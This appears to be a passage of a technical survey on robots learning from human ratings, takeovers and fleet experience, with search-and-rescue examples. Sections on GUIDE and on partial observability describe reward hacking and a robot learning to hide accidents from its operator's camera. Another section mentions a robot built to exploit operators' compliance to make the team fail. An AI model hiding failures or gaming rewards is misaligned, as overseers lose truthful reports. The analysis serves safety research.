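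The theory also assumes that the mentor and the machine both see the true state. If a sound slab and a rotten one look identical on the video, the mentor gives the same answer for both. The machine measures a distance of zero between them, so it treats the rotten slab as familiar and crosses it. The failure comes from the sensor, not the learning rule, so asking the mentor more often about the same video would not prevent it.

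The theorem keeps its form if the robot's belief, which the robot does know, replaces the hidden state. But a belief about 20 rooms takes 20 numbers even if the rooms are independent, for which the formula gives about 720,000 questions in a million steps. Computing the belief also requires a correct model of the sensors, which the robot may still be trying to learn. Plaut and colleagues list the assumption of full observability as a limitation of their model and leave removing it to future work.

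Recognising unfamiliar situations is hard even with good sensors. The algorithm needs exact distances between situations, measured in a description of the world for which local generalization holds, although it does not need to know the constant $L$. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and call building one a major open problem. For many simple policy classes, including a threshold on crack width, the proof also assumes that situations are not too concentrated in any one region. An adversary who can steer the robot into the situations it handles worst may violate that assumption.

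Finally, every guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance. If an operator's choices are safe with probability 0.999 at each step, the theorem offers at best a chance close to 37% that the machine will avoid catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. They also model the mentor as a fixed rule that gives the same answer in the same situation, however often the machine asks. Nobody could be that consistent while answering a question every three seconds for 28 hours, and only experiments can show how people respond to a learning machine.

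## Experiments in which people give a learning machine feedback in real time

A mentor who answers a machine's questions has to know the right action, but judging what the machine has just done is often easier. As Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a person may need to be an expert to fly a simulated helicopter, but not to see whether it is flying well. However, a rating comes after the action, so an operator with a "bad" button can only tell the search robot that it shouldn't have crossed a cracked slab, whereas a mentor can tell it not to cross.

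### Predicting the trainer's judgement

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), learns to predict how the trainer will rate an action $a$ in a state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In a simple version the prediction is a weighted sum of features of the situation, $\hat H(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)$, and each rating $h$ changes the weights by a small step $\alpha$ in proportion to the error:

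$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\big(h-\hat H(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a).$$

If the program predicted a rating of 0.2 for a fast turn round a blind corner and the operator gives −1, the error is −1.2, so the program lowers its predicted rating for that turn and for other actions with similar features. If the operator gives no rating, the program leaves its weights unchanged, because the operator may have looked away or left.

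TAMER chooses actions by their next predicted rating, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later consequences. This speeds up learning, since the program doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a result, but it also limits the machine to what the trainer can foresee. TAMER does not need random exploration. It repeats the action with the highest predicted rating until bad ratings lower that prediction below another action's. On a damaged floor this is safer than acting at random, but the robot must still try a dangerous action to learn that it is bad, unless the action resembles one that has already received a bad rating.

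The early results came from games. In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone reported that their program cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned alone. Their instructions to Tetris trainers for the 2009 study allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. A Tetris trainer sees the whole board, and losing a game does no harm. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks with many more input variables.

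### When "good" means "better than before"

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, but did not test this. Suppose the search robot usually takes 60 seconds to search a room. When it searches one in 40 seconds, the operator presses "good". A day later it usually takes 30 seconds, and the operator presses "bad" for the same 40-second search. TAMER then receives contradictory ratings of the same behaviour.

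*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced a method that expects such changes, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats a rating as an estimate of the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the machine takes action $a$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is what to expect if it follows that policy from the start. The difference is positive when the action is better than the machine's usual behaviour. COACH changes the policy's parameters directly, by

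$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,f_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the rating. A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the example, both ratings now make sense, because the 40-second search was first faster and then slower than usual.

There is some evidence that people rate in this way. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, reports that when COACH's developers showed people a series of good, average or bad behaviours, the ratings depended on what people were comparing. That supports the idea, but doesn't show that ratings equal the advantage. Trainers may also judge whether an action matches the behaviour they have in mind, or how good its immediate result is. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern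 and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can perform suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for, and proves that a modified version converges under each.

Ratings that compare an action with the robot's current behaviour are weak evidence that the action is safe. If the robot normally crosses cracked slabs at full speed, an operator may praise it for crossing one slowly, although it should not cross at all. Good ratings may therefore show only that the robot has improved.

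### Which action did the operator mean?

Ratings also arrive late, because people need time to see what happened and react. Knox and Stone found that people can rate each decision when decisions are several seconds apart, but not when the machine makes several per second.

Suppose the robot makes one decision per second and hits a door frame 8.6 seconds into a search. The operator presses "bad" at 9.6 seconds. One way to handle this delay is to spread the rating over everything the robot did in a window before the press. Warnell and colleagues used a window from 4 to 0.2 seconds before the press, which here runs from 5.6 to 9.4 seconds. The table compares this with a shorter window and with a fixed delay of one second.

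| Time | Robot's action | Window of 0.2–4 s | Window of 0.2–1 s | Fixed delay of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 s | Drives along the corridor | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 6–7 s | Turns towards the doorway | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 s | Starts to enter slowly | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| 8–9 s | Hits the door frame | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| 9–10 s | Backs away | 11% | 50% | 0 |

The program then fits its prediction for each action $i$ to the rating $h$, using that share as the weight $w_i$, by minimising $\sum_i w_i\big(h-\hat H(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$. A wide window almost always includes the action the person meant to rate, but it also means that harmless actions receive part of a bad rating. Over hundreds of presses, the harmless actions also receive good ratings and the errors partly cancel out, but a single building search may not provide that many presses.

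A fixed delay is more precise only if it is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to larger neural networks and found that a delay of just over one second worked for its task and trainers, whereas the original COACH had used 0.2 seconds. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used two seconds for a bowling game. In the example, with a delay of 0.2 seconds the feedback would punish the robot for backing away, which was the right response, and with a delay of two seconds it would punish the robot for entering slowly.

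A poor radio link makes this worse. If the video arrives two seconds late, the operator presses the button at 11.6 seconds, and a program that assumes a one-second delay assigns the feedback to whatever the robot was doing at 10.6 seconds. Software could correct for the video delay by recording which frame was on the screen at each press, but differences in people's reaction times would remain.

### Fifty trainers and a model that replaces them

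Most earlier studies of real-time ratings had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers themselves. For *GUIDE*, Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or algorithms. They told the participants only to judge how well the program was performing. Instead of pressing buttons, the participants hovered a mouse over a rating window, so the program received a number at every step. It shifted each number back by a fixed delay and added it to the reward from the game:

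$$r_t=r_t^{\text{human}}+r_t^{\text{game}}.$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learned from the sum. Meanwhile, a second neural network learned to predict the participant's ratings from the situation and the program's action. After 10 minutes the participant stopped giving ratings, and this network supplied them for another 10 minutes of training.

The program played three games. In bowling, it chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it explored a maze and saw only the parts it had uncovered. It lost one point per step and gained 10 for reaching the treasure, and each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds. In hide-and-seek, it had to catch an opponent that ran away by a fixed rule. The researchers tested each maze program on 100 unseen episodes every two minutes.

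All methods did about equally well at bowling. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human ratings, and GUIDE matched that algorithm in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 participants, GUIDE beat an adapted version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. After two minutes of feedback, programs trained by the 15 participants with the best cognitive test scores explored the maze more efficiently than the version without ratings, though the difference later disappeared.

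The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't isolate the benefit of continuous ratings, because GUIDE also used the game's reward, while the adapted Deep TAMER learned only from discrete positive and negative ratings. The result does show that untrained people can speed up learning within 10 minutes when success is rare and the program sees only part of the maze. This is useful evidence for search robots, although a robot, unlike the program in the maze, cannot start again every 15 seconds.

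Participants varied considerably in how well they taught. Before the training, they took six short tests of skills such as reacting quickly, predicting motion and mentally rotating shapes. Those with higher overall scores tended to train better programs, and the two tests of fitting and rotating shapes were the best predictors. In hide-and-seek, reaction speed also mattered, probably because faster ratings were easier to match to the right action. Zhang and colleagues did not try to correct for these differences. A rescue team that changes operators during a search could therefore change how well its robot learns.

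The network that replaces the person predicts ratings from only the situation and the action, but COACH is based on evidence that people's ratings also depend on the learner's current behaviour. When the person leaves, their standards stay fixed at the level the network has learned. Zhang and colleagues found the network's predictions on unseen attempts useful, but they checked them only by visual comparison and say it remains unclear how the network interprets behaviour.

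Adding ratings to the game's reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose an operator likes careful exploration and gives 1.5 points for every careful step. The game deducts one point per step, so the program gains 0.5 points for each careful step. If it finds the treasure after 10 steps, it earns $10\times0.5+10=15$ points, but if it wanders for 40 steps without finding anything, it earns 20. An attentive person would notice and stop giving points, but the network would keep giving them unless it had learned from examples of such wandering. This would be *reward hacking*, in which a program scores well on the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend.

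GUIDE runs on CREW (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), a platform that lets several people and programs share a game over a network, each as a player, viewer or host. Viewers can press buttons, give continuous ratings or take control. The platform can also record eye movements, pupil size, brain activity and heart signals alongside the program's actions. By running sessions in parallel, the researchers tested 50 people within a week. The GUIDE and CREW papers share tasks, lead authors and the number of participants, so they should not count as independent confirmations. CREW's main contribution is to make larger studies practical, including studies with harder tasks than those tested so far. Its sample environments include a search-and-rescue map.

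### When the person sees only part of the scene

An operator who sees only part of the scene can reward the wrong behaviour, even if their feedback is prompt and consistent. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

Suppose the search of a room is worth 10 points if all goes well. In one room out of five, the robot knocks over a shelf that blocks the doorway, and the search is worth −10. If the camera always shows the doorway, the operator's ratings match the true values, and both average

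$$0.8\times10+0.2\times(-10)=6.$$

Now suppose the robot turns its camera to the wall whenever a shelf falls, which wastes time worth one point. The operator sees only the wall, assumes the usual odds and gives 5 points, which is 6 minus one for the lost time. The average rating rises to $0.8\times10+0.2\times5=9$, while the true average falls to 5.8. A program that maximises ratings will learn to turn the camera away, even if it has no concept of deception.

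Suspecting an accident that is out of view only partly corrects the rating. If an operator who sees the wall assigns probability $p$ to an accident, the rating is $9-20p$. This is better than the −10 for a visible accident unless the operator is more than 95% sure. Leaving such searches unrated doesn't solve the problem either, because the training data then lacks those accidents.

The opposite error is to spend too much effort on looking good. Suppose the robot properly searches a distant room, which is worth 10 points, but the video link is down. The operator thinks there is an even chance that it did nothing, and gives 5. If the robot carries a recording back to the stairwell, the operator gives full credit for the search minus 3 points for the lost time, so the rating rises from 5 to 7 even though the true value falls from 10 to 7. After training on such ratings, the robot will drive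 back after every room. In a real search the recording might be worth the time, for instance if a commander needs it to decide where to send people, but then the true reward should include that benefit.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if the policy with the best ratings is worse than the truly best policy, it must show at least one of these behaviours relative to that policy. The theorem assumes that people judge based on what they believe about the things they cannot see, and that the same events always produce the same view. It covers comparisons between whole recorded runs rather than real-time ratings, but live ratings create the same incentive whenever a robot can influence what its operator sees.

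### The operator as part of the hidden state

Besides learning from a person's ratings, a machine can estimate the person's state. In a POMDP, the hidden state then becomes a pair $(x,z)$, where $x$ describes the building and $z$ describes the operator, for example whether they are alert or overloaded, whether they are willing to take advice, and which room they are heading for. The machine can update its belief about $z$ from what the operator does.

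Heart rate and gaze can supply some of the observations, as evidence about the person, whereas the brain-signal experiments of 2025 used people's reactions to errors as feedback on a robot. Drougard, Carvalho Chanel and colleagues (2017) proposed using physiological signals as evidence about the operator in *Mixed-initiative mission planning considering human operator state estimation based on physiological sensors*. They argued that designers often assume the operator can fix any problem, although stress and fatigue make operators fallible too. Their test case was a firefighting robot that a person could drive or leave to drive itself.

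*Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024) develops and tests a controller for a simulated firefighting mission. The robot has 10 minutes to put out as many fires as possible among nine trees, while the operator has to fill a water tank and repair its leaks. The controller decides whether the robot drives itself or the operator drives it, and whether to show alarms.

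The researchers built the controller from data on 18 earlier operators, for whom the settings had changed at random every 10 seconds. They labeled every moment of the best quarter of missions as good teamwork and of the worst quarter as poor teamwork, then trained classifiers to tell the two apart from heart signals, gaze and the operator's actions. They used the remaining missions to estimate how often teams moved between good and poor teamwork. They tested candidate policies in 10,000 plausible models and chose the one with the best median result. It would have been more cautious to compare the policies on the worst few percent of results.

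The policy stayed fixed while 26 new people used it. Only the controller's belief changed, and when the probability of poor teamwork became high enough, the robot started driving itself. The classifiers were right only about two thirds of the time, so if both kinds of error were equally common, each reading would roughly double or halve the odds. Starting from even odds, three poor readings in a row would reduce the probability of good teamwork to about 0.11. Three readings take half a minute at one every 10 seconds, but relying on several readings prevents a single mistaken one from taking control away from the operator.

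| How the robot was controlled | Mean fires put out | Median | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 17.9 | 20 | 4 |
| Always by the operator, with alarms | 22.7 | 22.5 | 6 |
| Switching according to the belief | 23.4 | 24 | 14 |
| Always by itself, with alarms | 25.6 | 27 | 9 |

Switching according to the belief was significantly better than switching at random, but not significantly better than leaving the operator in control throughout. Letting the robot drive itself gave the highest average, but Angelotti and colleagues exclude that option from their main comparison because critical missions require an attentive and responsible operator. The belief-based controller had the best worst-case result, which matters for safety, but one minimum among 26 people is weak evidence.

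The physiological measurements were also unstable. The classifiers relied heavily on how much the time between heartbeats varied, compared with a resting measurement taken before each mission. For one person, that resting value differed by a factor of eight between missions. An error in the resting value shifts every later reading in the same direction. The classifiers also made significantly different errors with the new participants than with the old ones in almost all conditions. Still, missions with a higher average belief in good teamwork tended to have higher scores (the rank correlation was 0.33).

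An operator's willingness to follow advice is easier to observe, because the operator responds to each piece of advice. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a robot across a frozen lake on an 8-by-8 grid. The person recognised slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear weather and 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy was 75% in both. The robot could allow a move, stop it or make a different one, with or without an explanation.

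The robot uses beta distributions, which are convenient for counting yes-or-no responses, to represent its belief about the operator's compliance. If it initially treats every compliance rate as equally likely and the operator then accepts one of four interventions, it estimates the rate as $(1+1)/(4+2)$, or one third. The robot then simulates how the game might continue, including the operator's likely reactions, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It needs no earlier data about people.

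In a first study with 30 participants, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. Teams scored highest when it took control, but most participants liked that version least. They preferred a robot that stopped them and explained why, although the explanations did not improve scores. In a second study with 28 new participants, teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams with the fixed rule, and 68% of the participants included in the analysis liked it best. Natarajan and colleagues also built a version that used the same model of the person to make the team fail, and it drove scores below zero. A machine with a good model of when people comply can therefore help or mislead them, depending on its reward. All participants came from one university campus, and each played only two rounds with each robot.

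A machine can also infer what the person is trying to do. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person and a program that divide nine tasks between them in a maze. The program tracks the person's movements and updates the probability of each possible destination. The model assumes that people nearly always head straight for their goal. With the model's parameters, a single step towards one destination and away from another multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 35. A firefighter who steps back to let a colleague pass would therefore badly mislead such a program.

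The study had no human participants, and inferring intent helped only slightly. The program's average reward was 776.1 when it knew the person's true goal, 775.2 when it inferred the goal and 773.4 when it had no information about it. Lin and colleagues correctly conclude that inferring the goal works nearly as well as being told it, but in this maze the program also did nearly as well with no information.

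These systems differ in what they learn before they meet a user and what changes afterwards:

| System | Learned beforehand | Changes during the interaction | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE, by Zhang and colleagues | Nothing about the task | Policy and model of the ratings | 50 |
| Firefighting robot, by Angelotti and colleagues | Policy, classifiers and model of the team | Belief about the team's performance | 26 |
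| Frozen lake, by Natarajan and colleagues | Nothing from data on people | Belief about compliance, and the plan based on it | 28 |
| Maze, by Lin and colleagues | Policy, trained on simulated people | Belief about the person's goal | None |

Of the four, only GUIDE learns live, and it does so in a game with resets. The other three adapt to the user through belief updates, and their designers still have to find out whether the models fit real operators.

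### Operators under load

A person's rating errors can be random or systematic. If an operator presses the wrong one of two buttons 20% of the time, the average rating of a good action falls from 1 to $0.8-0.2=0.6$. The machine still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Fatigue may be more harmful because it can change which actions get rated. A tired operator who praises successes but stops pressing "bad" gives TAMER only praise, so it will overestimate risky actions. Deliberately false ratings can do even more damage.

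The experiments are too short to show much about fatigue. GUIDE had people give ratings for 10 minutes per game. The firefighting study lasted about an hour and a half, with four 10-minute missions and breaks between them. Its participants did not report significantly more sleepiness at the end, but that is weak evidence about fatigue in the sixth hour of a night search.

Workload is easier to study in a short session, because a designer can give people several things to do at once. The firefighting participants reported a median workload of 65 on a standard questionnaire about effort when the robot switched modes according to its belief, compared with 71 when they always drove and 40 when the robot always drove itself. So the adaptive controller did not reduce the load much. It also could not use ratings, because participants gave none during the missions. GUIDE's participants did rate the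 learner continuously, but they had no other task.

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to combining the two. In their simulator, five drones defend an airport against an intruder, and an operator can take over one or more drones to correct them. The corrections also serve as examples for further training, much as interventions on physical robots do. They report that correcting trained drones required less mental effort than controlling untrained ones directly, and that such corrections were the most effective form of advice they tested. But controlling a whole fleet directly is exhausting, so this comparison doesn't show that an operator with other duties has enough attention left for teaching.

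Short games are good for comparing methods because every participant does the same task for the same time and the researchers know the true score. They can reveal large differences between people and between interfaces. But participants who can restart a maze have no reason to hesitate before letting the program try something. On a live mission, an operator who believes there are survivors under the floor may take over before the robot makes any mistake, and then the robot gets no rating for the action it was about to take.

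## Robot trials that learn from interventions and from shared experience

When an operator takes over before the robot makes a mistake, the robot gets a record of what a person did in that situation, but no rating. Several groups have built methods that learn from these records. The methods differ in how much of a robot's behaviour one correction can change and in how many robots share what they learn.

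### Learning only the settings of a planner

From 2020 onwards, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army Research Laboratory developed Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), a cautious approach that keeps a conventional navigation program and learns only its settings. This program, called a planner, repeatedly considers many short motions, discards those that would hit a known obstacle and picks the best of the rest. Its settings include the top speed, the number of motions to consider and the safety margin around obstacles. If a robot uses the same compromise settings everywhere, it may crawl through an open hall and still get stuck in a narrow doorway, because the safety margins on both sides fill the gap.

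APPL learns different planner settings for different surroundings. In one version, a person drives the robot through a whole course. The software divides the recording into stretches and, for each one, searches for the settings that would have made the planner drive most like the person. In another version, the person takes over only where the robot gets stuck or drives badly. The robot then uses the learned settings where it recognises the surroundings with enough confidence, and its default settings elsewhere. A third version learns from evaluative feedback.

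The researchers tried the intervention version on a physical robot in an obstacle course, where it did better than both the default settings and settings learned from a full demonstration. They also tested it in a second, unseen course and in 300 simulated environments. The robot learned its settings before these test runs, so this was closer to a between-mission update than to live learning.

The narrow scope protects the planner's collision check. A bad update can make the robot hesitant or too fast, but it can't teach the robot to accept a motion that the check rejects. Testing is also easier because, if six settings each have a permitted minimum and maximum, engineers can try all 64 combinations of extremes, which nobody can do with the parameters of a large neural network. However, the check covers only dangers that the planner represents, so a planner that represents only walls and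 furniture treats a cracked slab as free floor. The safety margin is also one of the settings, so the designer has to put a lower limit on it.

### How a takeover enters a replay buffer

Robots rarely have a reliable planner to tune for tasks such as folding a shirt. Researchers usually train a neural network to control the arms directly, so a correction can change far more of the robot's behavior than tuning a planner could.

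Many reinforcement learning methods store every step of experience in a *replay buffer*, as a record of the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The program repeatedly draws random records and uses them to train a *critic*, a network that predicts the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of an action. For each record, it moves the prediction towards

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

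which is the reward received plus the discounted value of what the current policy $\pi$ would do next. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic values more highly.

This formula does not depend on who chose the action $a$. Researchers call such methods *off-policy* because they can improve the current policy using actions that an older policy or a person chose. The program can therefore store the operator's takeover in the buffer like any other experience and reuse it many times.

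HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, is the usual reference point for this approach. It trains a policy for one task from demonstrations, interventions and the robot's own attempts. As Zhao, Jin and colleagues explain in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), such methods keep human data in a second buffer, leave a copy of each takeover in the main one, and draw half of each training batch from each buffer. If a session yields 10,000 steps of the robot's own actions and 500 steps of takeovers, the program draws each takeover step about 22 times as often as each of the robot's own steps. Zhao and colleagues consider this extra weight a key reason these methods succeed, because successful examples are scarce early in training.

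Reusing old records has drawbacks in a damaged building. A record from an hour ago may show the robot crossing a floor that has since weakened. Also, if sound and rotten slabs look the same on camera, the critic learns a single average value for both.

Takeovers can also make dangerous situations look safe. Suppose the robot drives to the edge of a hole, the operator steers it away and the search succeeds. Because success followed, the critic may give the robot's approach to the hole a high value. If the operator rescues the robot from that position 95% of the time and the robot alone would manage 30%, a value near 0.95 is right only while the operator is watching, or once the robot has learned the same manoeuvre. Some methods avoid this by treating the takeover as evidence about the robot's choice instead of copying the operator's actions. According to Zhao and colleagues, these methods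 have so far handled only simulations or simple real tasks.

### When the correction is poor

People who control robot arms remotely vary widely in skill. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six operators each tried 20 times to pack a phone and its accessories into a box by remote control. One succeeded 5 times and two succeeded 19 times. A robot that learns equally from every correction will therefore copy some clumsy ones.

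Zhao and colleagues look for poor corrections in the situations where people act inconsistently. They analysed 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. The operators' actions were similar when they picked up the knot, but varied much more at the stages that needed precision. Their method, SiLRI, requires the robot to stay close to human actions only where those actions agree:

$$\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s).$$

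Here $\beta(s)$ is the average human action in situation $s$, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the spread of human actions and $\kappa$ is a constant. A neural network estimates the average and the spread, because the robot also reaches situations where nobody took over. Training adds a penalty for breaking the limit, weighted separately for each situation. The weight rises while the robot's action is outside the limit and falls while it is inside.

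With $\kappa=1$, for example, if operators' headings through a doorway vary by 2 degrees, the robot must stay within 2 degrees of their average. If their headings across a field of rubble vary by 30 degrees, the robot may choose any heading within 30 degrees of the average and has to rely on its critic to pick one.

On two types of robot, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. It also reached 100% success on long tasks where other reinforcement learning methods struggled. The robot received 10 points for success and lost 0.05 for every other step, so the reward did not distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones.

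Operators can agree and still be wrong. If they all see the same misleading video, they may all steer the same wrong way, and SiLRI will keep the robot close to what they did. They can also disagree when each of them has chosen a safe action. If half of them pass a pillar 30 degrees to the left and half 30 degrees to the right, the average action is to drive straight into it. SiLRI's limit allows that action, so only the critic can rule it out, perhaps after a collision. The rule by Plaut and colleagues makes a machine ask for help when it has no close precedent, whereas SiLRI gives the robot more freedom where people disagree. That freedom is reasonable when an error means a dropped knot, but on a damaged floor the disagreement may be the best warning available.

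Corrections from too few people or places can make a robot perform worse, even when they contain no obvious mistakes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tests HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to take over and the robot learns to copy what the person does. Training on corrections from a single robot reduced the success rate at assembling a stool from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots the rate was 80.0%, but with 16 robots it was 63.3%, the same as before the training. The researchers suggest that the single-robot policy adapted too closely to one workplace and one operator's habits.

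The researchers also tried to filter the corrections. Their software skipped the first moments after each handover, when operators hesitate or move abruptly, and ignored the examples in each batch that the policy fitted worst. They acknowledge that a poor fit does not prove the human action was wrong. In a building search, for example, the software might ignore an operator's sudden stop in front of a cracked slab.

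### One robot that learns from takeovers

The same paper tests a method called RLT on one robot at a time, which is closer to a rescue robot's situation than fleet learning is. In RLT, a frozen pretrained model proposes each movement, and a small network that learns during the session adds a limited correction. Like APPL, RLT restricts what learning can change, but it limits how far the arms may depart from the proposed movement, which doesn't rule out collisions.

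The operator labeled each attempt a success or failure, took over in difficult parts for 5 to 10 attempts, and then went back to labeling until the robot needed more help. The researchers tested each resulting policy 120 times on two robots that were not used in training.

| Task | Success before | Success after RLT | Training attempts | Share under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 95.0% | 30 | 30% |
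| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 88.3% | 30 | 20% |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 75.8% | 70 | 40% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 80.8% | 100 | 80% |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 85.0% | 40 | 40% |

Only the improvement in phone charging is clearly larger than chance would explain with 120 trials. In stool assembly, people controlled the robot for about four fifths of the training, and success did not improve. Testing on other robots may understate the benefit to the robot that learned, which is the one that matters in a mission. Still, these results give little reason to expect a large improvement from a few dozen attempts.

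How a system decides when the operator should intervene also affects the operator's workload. HG-DAgger leaves the decision to the operator, who must then watch all the time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* mentions an alternative, ThriftyDAgger, which allocates a limited number of takeovers by how unfamiliar and how risky the situation appears. ThriftyDAgger needs good estimates of both, and a robot that cannot see the damage underneath a floor will underestimate the risk there.

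### Sixteen robots and one policy

A fleet of robots can collect in an afternoon the data that one robot would need days to collect. In *Learning While Deploying*, 16 two-armed robots shared one policy across eight tasks. Four robots restocked groceries in four different ways, such as putting items in a freezer. The other 12, three per task, brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. These longer tasks took three to five minutes per attempt.

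The robots did not start from scratch. The researchers first trained the policy and its critic on 652.5 hours of earlier data. People had demonstrated the tasks for about 337 of those hours and deliberately explored failures for another 188. The remaining 128 hours came from attempts by earlier policies. Live learning then ran for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours, in a repeated loop:

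1. Each robot runs the current policy until the attempt succeeds, fails or runs out of time. An operator takes over if necessary.
2. The robot uploads the whole attempt. In a profiled run, the central learner could typically use it 41 seconds later.
3. The learner draws about half of its training records from the earlier data and half from the new data, and updates the critic and the policy.
4. After every 50 training steps, the learner sends the new policy to all robots, which typically takes 38 seconds. Each robot loads it before its next attempt.

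No robot therefore changes its policy halfway through making tea. But the new policy goes straight into use without a separate test, so for safety purposes this is still live learning. A faulty update can also reach the entire fleet in about a minute, whereas it would affect only one robot if each learned separately.

The learner receives a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so it must infer which of thousands of small movements contributed. The robot chooses its movements in one-second blocks of 30. If each update passes the value of success back by only one block, a success after five minutes takes about 300 updates to affect the first block. During initial training on long tasks, the learner passed the value back ten blocks at a time. It returned to single blocks for live learning since longer stretches worked less well, perhaps because they mixed the robot's actions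 with an operator's.

The value of a new situation depends on what the robot will do in it. *Learning While Deploying* predicts how the critic's values are distributed over the recorded actions, and uses a high point in that distribution as the estimate. The average would be too low if the robot can learn to repeat the good actions, and the highest value over all possible actions would be too high because the critic may badly overrate actions that nobody has tried.

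Suppose the buffer contains ten ways to grasp a teapot from a given position. The critic gives five of them a value of 0.2, three a value of 0.5 and two a value of 0.8. The average is 0.41. The learner chooses its point in the distribution by

$$\tau=\tau_{\text{base}}-\alpha\mathcal H,$$

within fixed limits, where $\mathcal H$ measures how spread out the distribution is on a scale from 0 to 1. Here $\mathcal H$ is about 0.19. With the settings for the initial training ($\tau_{\text{base}}=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.3$), $\tau$ is about 0.54. At least 54% of the grasps have a value of 0.5 or less, so the learner uses 0.5. For live learning $\tau_{\text{base}}$ rises to 0.9, which makes $\tau$ about 0.84 and the value 0.8. The live learner thus assumes that the robot will manage one of the better grasps on record. This speeds up learning, but if the critic has overrated those grasps, the error spreads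 to every movement that leads up to them.

The policy step then makes highly valued actions more likely. Its target is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that the robots had learned from demonstrations alone. With the reported $\lambda=2$, two grasps that $\pi_\beta$ chooses equally often and that have values of 0.8 and 0.2 would get shares of about 57% and 43%. That is a small shift, but the robot makes a choice every second, so small shifts add up. An action that $\pi_\beta$ would never take stays at zero under this formula, although a neural network only approximates the target.

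The policy generates each block of movements by starting with random noise and refining it in many small steps. Passing the critic's gradient back through all of these steps at once is slow and unstable. The learner instead computes how to change the finished movement to raise its estimated value, then converts that change into a separate small correction for each refinement step. During live learning, it updates only the part of the model that generates movements and freezes the part that interprets images and instructions.

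The researchers compared the result with imitation of demonstrations, with HG-DAgger, and with RECAP, which trains in rounds on data the robots have already collected.

| Method | Average on the four long tasks | Average on all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| *Learning While Deploying*, initial training only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
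| *Learning While Deploying*, with live learning | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 that the paper calls an average success rate of 95% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks the robots completed. The grocery tasks count as success or failure. In the long tasks, human judges gave each of the five to eight stages 1 point, half a point if there was a retry or small imperfection, or 0. A robot that performs six of seven stages perfectly but never pours the tea would score 0.86.

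The table also shows that better use of the earlier data raised the overall score by 0.12 over imitation, before the four hours of live learning added another 0.07. On the long tasks, the two steps added about the same amount, 0.11 and 0.12. The experiment does not show that the policy had to change during the live hours. The researchers could have tested this by collecting another 60 robot-hours with a frozen policy and then retraining it with the same method. RECAP learned from two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, but with a different training method, so comparing the two does not answer the question.

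### Ninety-six robots that copy their own successes

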